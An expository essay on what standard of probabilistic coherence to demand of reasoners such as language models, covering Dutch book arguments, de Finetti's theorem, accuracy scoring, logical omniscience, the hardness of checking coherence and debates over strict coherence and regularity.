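# What standard of coherence to demand of AI reasoners

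## Bets, sure loss and the problem of logical truths

Coherence, in probability theory, is a condition on how a reasoner's degrees of belief fit together. A person who gives a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 50% chance to no rain has made a mistake whatever the weather, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked, almost in passing, that a cunning bettor could take money from such a person whatever happened. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti turned the idea into a definition in 1937, when he identified degrees of belief with betting odds and called them coherent if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers this history and the long dispute over what the argument proves.

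Language models have given a new use to the old question of what standard of coherence to demand of a reasoner. A model will report a probability for almost any statement on request, from tomorrow's weather to an open conjecture in mathematics, and anyone who relies on these probabilities needs a standard for judging them. De Finetti's standard is the obvious candidate and works well for the weather, but for mathematics it requires more than any reasoner with limited computing power can deliver, which leaves open what to demand instead.

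### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 or, for a language model, the probability it reports when asked for one. A credence in a statement can be read as the fair price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in "rain" will either buy or sell the bet on rain at 0.60. The buyer gains 0.40 if it rains and loses 0.60 if it does not. The price is fair in the sense that the gain and the loss, weighted by the reasoner's own credences, cancel: 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.

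A world is a way things could be that settles every statement under discussion. If the only question is whether it rains, there are two worlds, one with rain and one without. Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.6 to "rain" and 0.5 to "no rain", and buys a bet on each at those prices. The two bets cost 1.10 together. Exactly one of them pays 1.00, so the reasoner loses 0.10 in either world.

| | World with rain | World with no rain |
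|---|---|---|
| Bet on "rain", bought at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Bet on "no rain", bought at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Both bets together | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A sure loss, or Dutch book, is a finite set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own prices, that together lose money in every world considered. Prices that are too low produce a sure loss, as do prices that are too high. If the reasoner prices "rain" at 0.5 and "no rain" at 0.4, an opponent can buy both bets from it for 0.90 and collect 1.00 whether or not it rains, so the reasoner loses 0.10. In general, if the two prices are p and q, a reasoner who buys both bets ends with 1 − (p + q) in each world, and one who sells both ends with (p + q) − 1. The reasoner avoids a sure loss in both cases only if p + q = 1.

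The loss is "sure" only if the two sides place the bets and settle them. An opponent may never turn up, and a reasoner can always decline to bet. The purpose of the bets is to expose a fault in the prices. In the rain example, the opponent needs only to add the two prices, with no forecast or knowledge of the climate. Coherent prices can still be inaccurate. A price of 0.99 on "rain" and 0.01 on "no rain" is coherent even during a drought.

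For a finite set of events, the rules of probability are these, with P(A) for the price of the bet on A:

- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is true in every world.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if no world makes both A and B true.

"Rain" and "no rain" are never true together, and one of them is true in every world, so their prices must add up to 1. If each world has a weight of 0 or more, the weights sum to 1, and the price of each statement is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, then the prices obey the rules. By a theorem that goes back to de Finetti, prices of this kind are exactly the ones that allow no sure loss.

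Even this much can be hard for a machine. Fifty logically independent statements generate 2^50 worlds, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates as 1,125,899,906,842,624. Without further assumptions, such as the probabilistic independence of some statements from others, a program would have to store a weight for each world.

This discussion is about coherence of belief. Coherence of preference, which concerns what a reasoner would choose over what, has its own literature and matters here only where an argument about belief depends on it. The betting argument depends on it only when it adds up separate bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. There is nothing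 wrong with his credences. The usual remedy is to treat the prices as those of an imagined reasoner who cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

### Statements with the same answer in every world

The rule that P(A) = 1 applies to every statement A that is true in every world, however hard it may be to recognise as such. The rule seems harmless when A is "it will rain or it will not". Anyone who prices a bet on that statement at 0.90 can expect an opponent to buy it and collect 1.00.

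The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the bet could pay. The digit is the same in every possible world, so a bet on the right digit is worth 1 in all of them and a bet on any of the other nine is worth 0. Any other set of prices is open to a sure loss.

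Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi and expects most readers to give each candidate a credence of about 1/10. These credences are incoherent by the classical standard, even though they add up to 1, as prices on exclusive alternatives should, and favour no digit without a reason. An opponent who knew the digit would buy the bet on it for 0.10 and collect 1.00, leaving the reasoner 0.90 down in every world. That loss is nine times as large as the one in the rain example, though these credences seem much more sensible.

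Philosophers call the underlying demand logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one knows. People and machines are ordinarily in a state of logical uncertainty instead, unsure of some statements whose truth or falsity already follows from what they accept. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a £100 prize for finding the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The factors, 181 and 457, follow from simple arithmetic that any educated person accepts, but few people would win the prize. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. If two logically omniscient players cared only about the result, they would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

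Being a little unsure of the premises does not help either. Suppose that A and B together entail C, and that each has a price above 0.99. C can be false only in worlds where A or B is false, and those worlds have a total weight below 0.02, so the price of C must be above 0.98. To be coherent, a reasoner that is nearly certain of both premises must therefore be nearly certain of the conclusion, even if it has not noticed that the conclusion follows.

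### The Riemann hypothesis

A striking recent case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was still open in early 2025. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described how they wrote an exact statement of it for Mathlib, the shared library of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library had no proof of it at the time. Anthropic reported that as late as August 2026 its AI system, Claude, tried the problem at the request of its staff and could not resolve it, though the attempt produced a different new result. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. Alpöge calls the hypothesis a demand for "optimal control on the count of prime numbers of a given size".

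The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, certified it as correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separately written programs had checked the proof.

If a mathematician or a language model had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis in 2025, an opponent could have bought a bet from the reasoner for 0.90 that was bound to pay 1.00. The reasoner would have lost 0.10 in every world, as with the rain. By the classical standard, the credence guaranteed a loss from the day the reasoner formed it, though nobody alive could have shown this.

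To say that the Riemann hypothesis is true "in every world" means that it follows from the axioms, even though a world in which the primes fall differently seems easy to imagine. Each step of a proof preserves truth, so a theorem is true wherever its axioms are true. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked which axioms the proof uses and found only the three that are standard in Lean. If a world must satisfy these axioms to count as possible, then the hypothesis is true in every possible world, and it already was in 2025. The proof added to what people know without changing which worlds are possible. "Rain" is different because no axiom settles it, so it is true in some possible worlds and false in others.

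Reasoners in 2025 could work out that if the axioms settled the hypothesis, every price strictly between 0 and 1 was open to a sure loss. An opponent could profit by buying the bet from them if the hypothesis was true, or by selling it to them if it was false, though they did not know which it was. (It was also conceivable that the axioms left the hypothesis undecided, in which case an intermediate price would have been safe.) Oddly, by this standard a reasoner who picks 0 or 1 by tossing a coin has some chance of being coherent, while one who weighs the evidence and arrives at 0.9 has none, unless the axioms leave the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about any statement that one knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood without knowing which, and adds that the intermediate credence still seems more rational because it reflects the evidence.

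A defender of the classical standard can reply that it describes an ideal. People don't abandon the ideal of consistent belief because they contradict themselves, and a reasoner with credence 0.9 in a theorem does fall short of knowing it. That is fair, but an ideal that ranks Yuan's ten equal credences as a worse failure than 0.6 and 0.5 on the weather is of little use for telling careful reasoners from careless ones, which is the purpose of judging an AI system. The two failures also differ in kind. The opponent can construct the losing bets on rain from the prices alone, because those prices conflict with each other. The 0.9 on the Riemann hypothesis need not conflict with any other price the reasoner has set, and the opponent needs a proof to exploit it with confidence. The original argument was persuasive largely because the opponent knew nothing the reasoner did not, which is no longer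 true in the mathematical cases.

### Four choices inside any standard

De Finetti's definition combines several choices that one can make separately. A standard of coherence must specify which worlds count, how bad the loss must be, whether the reasoner must name one price or two, and who must be able to find the bets.

The choice of worlds contributes most to the trouble with mathematics. Some versions of the rules require a price of 1 only for tautologies, the truths that hold by virtue of words like "and", "or" and "not". Others extend this to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths, such as that nothing is both red and green all over. Each extension removes worlds, which makes it easier for a loss to occur in all those that remain. One could instead admit worlds in which the Riemann hypothesis is false, so that a price of 0.9 on it in 2025 was safe from sure loss. But if one also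 admits a world in which "rain" and "no rain" are both true, the two bets pay 2.00 there against a cost of 1.10, so the loss is no longer sure and even plainly incoherent prices pass the test.

De Finetti's standard rules out only prices that guarantee a loss. It allows a reasoner to price a bet on rain at 1 while a dry day is still possible, even though buying the bet at that price breaks even if it rains and loses the whole stake if it doesn't. Philosophers call this standard weak coherence to distinguish it from strict coherence, which rules out any set of acceptable bets that can lose in some possible world but can't gain in any.

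The demand for a single price is also open to question. A reasoner with little evidence about the weather might pay at most 0.50 for the bet on rain and sell it for no less than 0.70. A standard can allow this gap or treat it as an evasion.

De Finetti's criterion depends only on whether losing bets exist, not on whether anyone can find them. If a sure loss had to be one that somebody could foresee, a reasoner could put a positive price on a mathematical falsehood without fault for as long as nobody knew it was false. We would still have to specify whether that somebody is the reasoner, a rival with the same computing power or the best mathematician alive. No limit of this kind matches the classical standard, because no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. The losing bets in the examples vary widely in how hard they are to find. A child can find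 the ones on the weather, and a computer needs a moment to factor 82,717, but the 10^100th digit of pi may stay out of everyone's reach. Under a standard that counted only losses somebody could demonstrate, 0.9 on the Riemann hypothesis would have been acceptable in 2025 but would have become a fault in November 2026, when any opponent could download the proof.

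## No sure loss in any logically possible world

De Finetti's classical standard rules out only prices that lose money in every logically possible world. It has remained in use despite its difficulty with mathematics for two good reasons. A theorem establishes exactly which prices it allows, and an argument about accuracy, which involves no betting, leads to the same prices.

### De Finetti's theorem

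If a reasoner's prices break the rules of probability, some finite set of bets at those prices loses money in every world. The converse also holds, so no such set exists if the prices obey the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. It matters as much as the original theorem, since there would be little point in obeying the rules if reasoners who did so were open to sure losses too.

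The second direction follows from taking averages. Prices that obey the rules come from weights on the worlds, so the price of each bet equals its weighted average payout. The average gain from buying or selling a bet at that price is zero, and so is the average gain from any combination of such bets. A combination that lost in every world would have a negative average gain, so no combination does.

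The first direction uses geometry. Suppose the reasoner prices n statements. Each world is then a point in n-dimensional space, with a coordinate of 1 for each statement true in that world and 0 for each false one. The weighted averages of these points form a shape without dents or holes, called their convex hull, and the coherent price lists are exactly the points in it. In the rain example, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hull is the line segment between them, where the two prices add up to 1. The prices (0.6, 0.5) add up to 1.1, so they lie outside the hull.

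Call the reasoner's prices q, and suppose they lie outside the hull. Some point c of the hull is nearest to q. Let x = c − q be the arrow from the prices to that point, and let an opponent trade along it, buying x₁ units of the first bet if x₁ is positive, selling if it is negative, and so on down the list. In a world w the opponent's profit is

x₁(w₁ − q₁) + … + xₙ(wₙ − qₙ),

which is never less than the squared length of the arrow. If it were less in some world, one could move from c a little way towards that world, stay inside the hull and come closer to q, although c was supposed to be the nearest point. From (0.6, 0.5) the nearest coherent point is (0.55, 0.45), so the arrow is (−0.05, −0.05). The opponent sells the reasoner a twentieth of each bet and makes 0.005 in either world. Twenty times that is the 0.10 that the reasoner lost on the two whole bets. *Probabilism for Stochastic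 Theories* (2018) traces the idea to de Finetti, who saw that a Dutch book exists wherever a flat boundary separates the credences from the coherent set.

Incoherent prices allow sure gains as well as sure losses. An opponent who took the wrong side of the two rain bets would pay the reasoner 0.10 whatever the weather. The philosopher Alan Hájek gave the name "Czech Book Argument" to the parallel argument that one should therefore break the rules. He answered it by assuming that reasoners accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. A coherent reasoner will then take a sure gain when offered one, but only an incoherent reasoner will take a sure loss.

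### Accuracy without bets

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended the rules of probability without appealing to money, arguing that breaking them reduces accuracy. De Finetti had already worked out the mathematics for one measure of accuracy, the squared error or Brier score. This score counts truth as 1 and falsity as 0, squares each credence's distance from the correct value and adds up the results, so lower totals are better.

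If it rains, credences of 0.6 in "rain" and 0.5 in "no rain" receive a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.41. Moving them to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the penalty to 0.405. If it does not rain, the same move lowers the penalty from 0.61 to 0.605. The reasoner can therefore be certain that the change helps without knowing whether it will rain. The improvement of 0.005 is the squared length of the arrow that gave the losing bets, and in general the nearest coherent point beats the original credences by at least the squared length of that arrow in every world. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that exactly the same credences pass de Finetti's betting test and his penalty test.

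Squared error is a proper score, one under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its actual credence. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster with a credence of 0.6, who expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.48 and the exaggerated one only 0.47. Such a score rewards insincerity, and it also gives no reason to repair the rain credences:

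| Penalty | Weather | Credences 0.6 and 0.5 | Credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (proper) | Rain | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Squared error (proper) | No rain | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Logarithmic (proper) | Rain | 1.204 | 1.196 |
| Logarithmic (proper) | No rain | 1.609 | 1.597 |
| Plain distance (not proper) | Rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plain distance (not proper) | No rain | 1.10 | 1.10 |

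Predd and colleagues proved the result for every continuous proper score and every finite list of statements. Any incoherent list of credences has a coherent rival that scores better in every world, though which rival may depend on the score. No coherent list has a rival that does at least as well in every world. This follows from propriety, because a coherent reasoner's weights on the worlds give its credences a better average score than any rival, whereas a rival that did at least as well in every world would have an average at least as good.

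Correcting incoherent credences can greatly reduce their error. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.95 in "it will rain this afternoon" and 0.55 in "it will rain at some time today", although the first entails the second. Moving both to 0.75 lowers the total squared error from 0.205 to 0.125 if it rains in the afternoon, from 1.205 to 1.125 if the day stays dry, and from 1.105 to 0.625 if it rains only in the morning.

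The theorem shows that each incoherent list has a better coherent alternative, but not that coherent reasoners are more accurate in general. On a dry day, the coherent credences of 0.99 in rain and 0.01 in no rain have a squared error of 1.96, more than three times that of the incoherent credences 0.6 and 0.5. The accuracy argument also has the same problem with mathematics. A proof in November 2026 established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a credence of 0.9 in it in 2025 had a squared error of 0.01 in every possible world, and a credence of 1 would have had none. But reasoners in 2025 had no proof, so they could not tell whether the better credence was 1 or 0.

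### A test that needs no outcomes

A test of coherence needs only a forecaster's answers, whereas a test of calibration must compare its probabilities with what happened, which can take years. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore proposes testing AI systems for coherence. The evaluator invents a set of possible outcomes, such as the combinations of rain and sun tomorrow in Boston and New York, groups them into overlapping events, and asks a language model for the probability of each event. The evaluator already knows which events exclude or entail one another because it built them. A standard optimisation method can then compute the largest loss that the answers guarantee, which becomes a score for the model or a penalty in its training.

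Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts most weight on the "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem. If a model passes, some single probability distribution would produce its answers, so no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent. A model can pass tests of selected rules and still be incoherent. Suppose at most one of three runners can win a race, and a model gives them chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Every pair of answers passes, because no two add up to more than 1. But all three add up to 1.2, so an opponent who sells the model a bet on each runner at those prices collects 1.20 and pays out at most 1.00.

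The guarantee covers only the answers collected, and a new question may expose a conflict. Andrews suggests fixing a role for each batch of questions, such as that of a weather forecaster, since it is unclear why a model's answers in different roles should agree. If rewording a question within a role changes the answer, that does count as a violation. A model with a terrible set of beliefs can still pass every test of this kind, so Andrews proposes using the penalty alongside tests against outcomes and other training signals.

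The classical standard works best when the evaluator chooses events whose logical relations are clear. But it applies to everything a reasoner has a credence in, including statements whose logical relations nobody has worked out.

### No program is coherent about arithmetic

A reasoner that is coherent about arithmetic gives credence 1 to every sentence the axioms prove and 0 to every sentence they refute, whatever credences it gives to those they leave undecided. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes this as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever, and notes that no computable assignment of probabilities achieves it, by an argument like those of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing.

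Suppose a program P takes any sentence of arithmetic, always finishes, and assigns credence 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. We can then write a second program, D, that forms the sentence "D outputs 1" and runs P on it. (A program can refer to its own text, and arithmetic can express what programs do.) If P's credence in the sentence is above ½, D outputs 0. Otherwise, D outputs 1.

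If D outputs 0, retracing its computation gives an arithmetic proof that "D outputs 1" is false, so P must have assigned that sentence probability 0. But D outputs 0 only when P assigns the sentence a probability above ½. If D outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem, so P must have assigned it probability 1. But D outputs 1 only when P assigns it ½ or less. Both cases are contradictory, so P cannot exist if the axioms are consistent.

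The argument puts no limit on P's speed, memory or training, so it applies to any future AI system. It also doesn't depend on any fact about human mathematicians. For any finite list of sentences, some program prints coherent credences, since it can store a table of the right answers, but no single program works for all sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs coherent probabilities for arithmetic that meet a weaker condition, computability in the limit. A program can approach these probabilities by revising its estimates forever, but it cannot in general determine how close they are.

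### Coherence is hard to check even in simple logic

If every sentence is built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", a computer can identify every logical truth by checking the worlds one at a time. Coherence is then possible in principle, and the obstacle is the time this checking takes.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies this problem, which the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had posed. In Nilsson's example, A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, so "if A then B" cannot have probability 0.6. The conditional here counts as true exactly when A is false or B is true. A is false with probability 0.2 and B is true with probability 0.3, so the conditional's probability is at most 0.5.

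Such reasoning is easy with three sentences, but for long lists the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if the proof is hard to find. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

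The short proof of coherence is a list of worlds with their weights. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that if m prices are coherent, some set of at most m + 1 worlds can carry all the weight. For fifty independent statements, 51 worlds out of more than 10^15 are enough to prove that the prices are coherent. Checking a given list takes only simple addition, but finding the right 51 worlds is hard. The opponent's problem is no easier, because even with a complete set of bets, it may be hard to work out whether the bets win in every world.

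Testing coherence is NP-complete even when every sentence has the form "this or that", although without probabilities a computer can quickly decide whether such sentences can all be true together. The proof uses a puzzle in which each point in a network must be coloured red, blue or green so that no two linked points match. For each point, a reasoner sets a price of 1/3 on each of "it is red", "it is blue" and "it is green", and a price of 1 on its never having two colours at once. For each link, the reasoner sets a price of 1 on the two ends never sharing a colour. If these prices are coherent, then in any world with positive weight each point has exactly one colour and no linked points match, so that world solves the puzzle. Conversely, rotating the colours of one solution gives three solutions, and a weight of 1/3 on each reproduces all the prices. The prices are therefore coherent exactly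 when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test of coherence would also quickly solve the puzzle, which is itself NP-complete.

This kind of hardness applies to the worst cases. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found a fast method for two-part sentences whose connections never form a loop. Andrews's test avoids the problem by keeping the number of worlds small. Another option is to look only for conflicts among a few statements. Dragonevskiy (2026) observes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking every group of a fixed size, such as all pairs or all triples, takes work that grows only moderately with the number of statements.

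Partial repairs are also worth making when a reasoner can't reach full coherence. Dragonevskiy extends the argument of Predd and colleagues to show that moving credences to the nearest point that satisfies such a limited check reduces squared error in every world, even if the result is still incoherent. Suppose the model first gave the three runners 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The first two fail a check on pairs, and the nearest repair is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The squared error falls from 0.62 to 0.54 if either of the first two wins, from 1.62 to 1.14 if the third wins, and from 1.02 to 0.54 if none of them does.

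### Whether an ideal must be within reach

No human or machine can fully satisfy the standard, and many critics conclude that it is wrong. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, sets out their argument before rejecting it. The critics assume that people can do whatever they ought to do. If rationality requires logical omniscience, then people ought to be logically omniscient. They can't be, so rationality does not require it.

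Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, replies that many useful scales have an end that nobody can reach. No car is perfectly efficient, but a more efficient car is better, other things being equal. Similarly, we can call a person with paranoid delusions irrational without suggesting that the person could do better. Smithies replies that the critics use "ought" in two senses. In a thin sense, people ought to meet any ideal that applies to them, whether or not they can. In a thick sense, which goes with praise and blame, they ought to do something only if they can. The critics' first premise is true only in the thin sense and their second only in the thick sense, so the premises are never both true in the same sense.

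The philosopher Isaac Levi offered another defence, which separates commitment from performance. Someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic is committed to the correct factors of 82,717, much as someone who makes a promise is committed to keeping it, and failing to find them in ten seconds is a failure of performance. On this view, coherence describes a reasoner's commitments taken together. This explains why people who accept the axioms are committed to theorems they haven't proved, but it gives little help to a reasoner who must decide what to bet before finishing the calculation.

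Christensen, followed by Smithies, uses an example of two hikers to explain why the ideal should include all of logic but not all the facts about the weather. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. Cherry knows the general rule but not that Kelly is near a cub, so she doesn't conclude that Kelly is in danger either. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Correcting every mistake like Kelly's would eventually lead to logical omniscience, but Cherry still wouldn't know where the cub is.

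These replies show that an ideal may be unreachable. An evaluator also needs to know which of two imperfect reasoners is closer to it, and the defence has trouble answering that. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences that logic refutes, all so complicated that the reader can only guess which are which. The sensible credence is 0.5 in each. A reader who guessed 0 or 1 for every sentence and happened to be right would match the ideal perfectly, but only by luck. Smithies concludes that closeness to the ideal must depend on the quality of the reasoning, not on the distance between the credences and the correct ones. Squared error does favour 0.5 over guessing, since staying at 0.5 gives a total of exactly 25, whereas choosing 0 or 1 by coin toss gives 50 on average. But someone who has only a model's reported probabilities cannot see how it arrived at them, and all hundred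 of the sensible credences violate the classical standard.

Christensen defends unreachable ideals in general, but he came to doubt that coherence is one of them. Suppose he has proved a theorem and checked the proof several times. He still should not bet his house against a nickel that it is correct, because he has made mistakes before. Then a trusted colleague tells him that a friend has been putting a drug in people's coffee that causes unnoticed reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it. Staying certain of the theorem would now be clearly irrational, even if he belongs to the lucky 1% and the proof is perfect. Yet coherence requires certainty, since the theorem is true in every logically possible world. He could easily be certain if he chose, so limited ability is not the problem. Christensen argues that even a flawless reasoner would face the same problem, because it would lack good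 enough evidence to be certain that it is flawless. A reasoner in this position cannot at once respect logic, respect the evidence about itself, and let doubts about its reasoning lower its confidence in the results.

Smithies accepts that ideal rationality requires taking the bet on the house. Ordinary rationality, which allows for human limitations, requires refusing it. Anyone who wants an AI system with a known error rate in its proofs to refuse such a bet is relying on the ordinary standard, which the classical theory does not supply.

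## No possible loss without a possible gain

De Finetti's standard requires certainty about every theorem, but it permits certainty about tomorrow's weather too. Suppose a reasoner prices "snow tomorrow" at 0 and "no snow" at 1, although snow is possible. The prices add up to 1, so no set of bets at those prices loses whether or not it snows. But the reasoner regards 0 as a fair price for the bet on snow, so it will sell for nothing a bet that pays 1 if it snows. It then owes 1 if snow falls and gains nothing otherwise.

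In 1955 Abner Shimony proposed a standard, strict coherence, that excludes such prices. It requires that any set of acceptable bets that loses in some world gains in another. Philosophers use the term "weak Dutch book" for a set that can lose but cannot gain. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) records that Shimony called the standard "coherence" and John Kemeny called it "strict fairness". The present name comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose work on probability had prompted interest in the standard. De Finetti was not persuaded that his own condition needed strengthening.

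### Regularity

Carnap had studied a condition now known as regularity, which requires every event that is true in at least one world to have a price above 0. Equivalently, only events true in every world have a price of 1. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, by Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, gives the theorem that connects regularity with betting. Prices on a finite algebra are strictly coherent exactly when they are coherent and regular. A finite algebra is a finite collection of events that contains the negation of each member and the conjunction of any two. Shimony proved that strict coherence requires regularity. Kemeny proved the converse in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), where he called the additional axiom "highly controversial".

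The snow bet shows why regularity is necessary, since a reasoner that prices any possible event at 0 will give away a bet on it. Regularity is sufficient because regular prices come from positive weights on all the worlds. At these prices, any set of bets has a weighted average gain of zero. If the set loses in one world, that loss has a positive weight, so a gain in some other world must offset it.

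A reasoner can violate strict coherence without stating a price of 0. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* describes a reasoner that is equally confident of "rain" and of "rain and heat". Suppose it prices both bets at 0.50, and each pays 1.00 if it wins. An opponent buys the bet on "rain" from the reasoner and sells it the bet on "rain and heat", so the payments cancel. The payouts also cancel on a hot, wet day, and neither bet pays on a dry day. On a cool, wet day, the reasoner pays out 1.00 and receives nothing. Its two prices together imply a probability of 0 for cool rain.

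The same essay proves that a weak Dutch book exists whenever no regular set of probabilities could produce the stated prices. The proof uses the geometry of the classical theorem. Coherent price lists form the convex hull of the worlds, and the strictly coherent ones are those not on its edge. With only "rain" and "no rain" to price, the hull is a line segment, and strict coherence excludes its two endpoints.

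### How strong the betting argument is

Keeping the snow bet is better than giving it away if it snows, and no worse if it doesn't. In decision theory, this makes giving it away a weakly dominated option, and choosing such an option looks like a mistake even when no loss is certain.

This argument is more fragile than the one against a sure loss, because it works only if the reasoner accepts bets that it regards as exactly fair. Suppose the reasoner that priced "rain" at 0.60 and "no rain" at 0.50 now insists on a margin of 0.001 on every bet. It buys the two bets for 1.098 and still loses 0.098 whatever the weather. If the reasoner in the snow example insists on the same margin, it sells the bet for 0.001 and keeps that money if no snow falls. There is now a possible gain, so the weak Dutch book has disappeared, though the credence in snow is still 0. A reasoner that quotes a range, with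 a selling price above its buying price, can escape in the same way.

The accuracy argument for classical coherence doesn't rule out certainty of "no snow" either. It rules out credences only if some alternative scores better in every world, and under any proper score, no alternative scores better than this certainty if no snow falls.

### Certainty that evidence cannot undo

A better reason to avoid credences of 0 and 1 is that a reasoner using the standard Bayesian rule can never revise them. When it learns E, it replaces its credence in H with P(H and E) divided by P(E). If P(H) is 0, then P(H and E) is also 0, so its credence in H stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

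Suppose a coin is either fair or has two heads, and it comes up heads 20 times in a row. A reasoner that began with a credence of one in a million in the two-headed coin now has a credence of about 0.51, because the run was 1,048,576 times as likely with that coin as with a fair one. After 30 heads, its credence exceeds 0.999. A reasoner that began with a credence of 0 is still at 0. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1980 that such stubbornness is unreasonable, and for a question like this one he seems plainly right.

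The rule is awkward for regularity, though, because a reasoner that learns E by it ends with a credence of 1 in E. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, describes a scientist who updates on an experimental result and later discovers that an assistant misreported the measurement. Under the rule, the scientist can't then lower their credence in the reported result. Lewis required regularity only of a reasoner's initial credences. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, finds that restriction hard to justify, since a reasoner can foresee from the start that it may become certain of something false. Richard Jeffrey's alternative rule lets evidence shift credences without making any statement certain.

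Rescorla prefers to extend the standard approach to evidence that had probability 0. The ratio is undefined for such evidence, but Andrei Kolmogorov's more general definition supplies the conditional probabilities, and learning the evidence can remove a certainty. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues similarly against Lewis that a credence can rise from 0 if conditional credences are basic and not defined by the ratio. This reply works only when the new evidence had a credence of 0. In the coin example, the run of heads had a positive probability throughout, so the stubborn reasoner still doesn't change their mind.

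### Too many outcomes

In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek (2012) rejects strict coherence because he rejects regularity. His talk *Staying Regular?* uses the example of a dart with an infinitely fine tip, thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1. It can land on any point, but almost all the points must have probability 0. At most 9 points can have a probability above 1/10, since 10 of them would add up to more than 1. At most 99 can have a probability above 1/100, and so on. Every point with a positive probability is in one of these finite groups, so all such points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the line has more points than any numbered list can hold. The argument applies even if the dart is more likely to land on some parts of the line than others.

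A countably infinite set causes a milder problem. In a lottery over all the whole numbers, the probabilities can be regular, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but only if the lottery is unfair. If every number had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1.

Lewis and Brian Skyrms replied with infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Each point on the line can then have the same infinitesimal probability. Hájek answers by throwing the dart at a line that includes the infinitesimals too, and predicts an arms race in which each richer system of numbers is answered with a larger set of outcomes. Mancosu and Massas (2023) proved in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory* that if every set of outcomes is to have a probability, regularity requires a number system larger than the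 set of outcomes. Thomas Hofweber accepts this and proposes choosing the numbers to suit each problem. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) also defend infinitesimals in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, with a theory that keeps probabilities regular on sets as large as the line. Easwaran objects that infinitesimals draw finer distinctions than anyone's credences contain.

Another response is to allow a credence of 0 in some possible events and change the theory of choice. Hájek compares having a ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½ with having no ticket. Both have an expected value of 0, but the ticket might win money and can't lose any, so he concludes that rational choice depends on more than expected value. By the same reasoning, someone with a credence of 0 in snow could refuse to give the bet away. This leaves the problem of ranking a possible event above an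 impossible one when both have a credence of 0. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to the solutions suggested by de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran.

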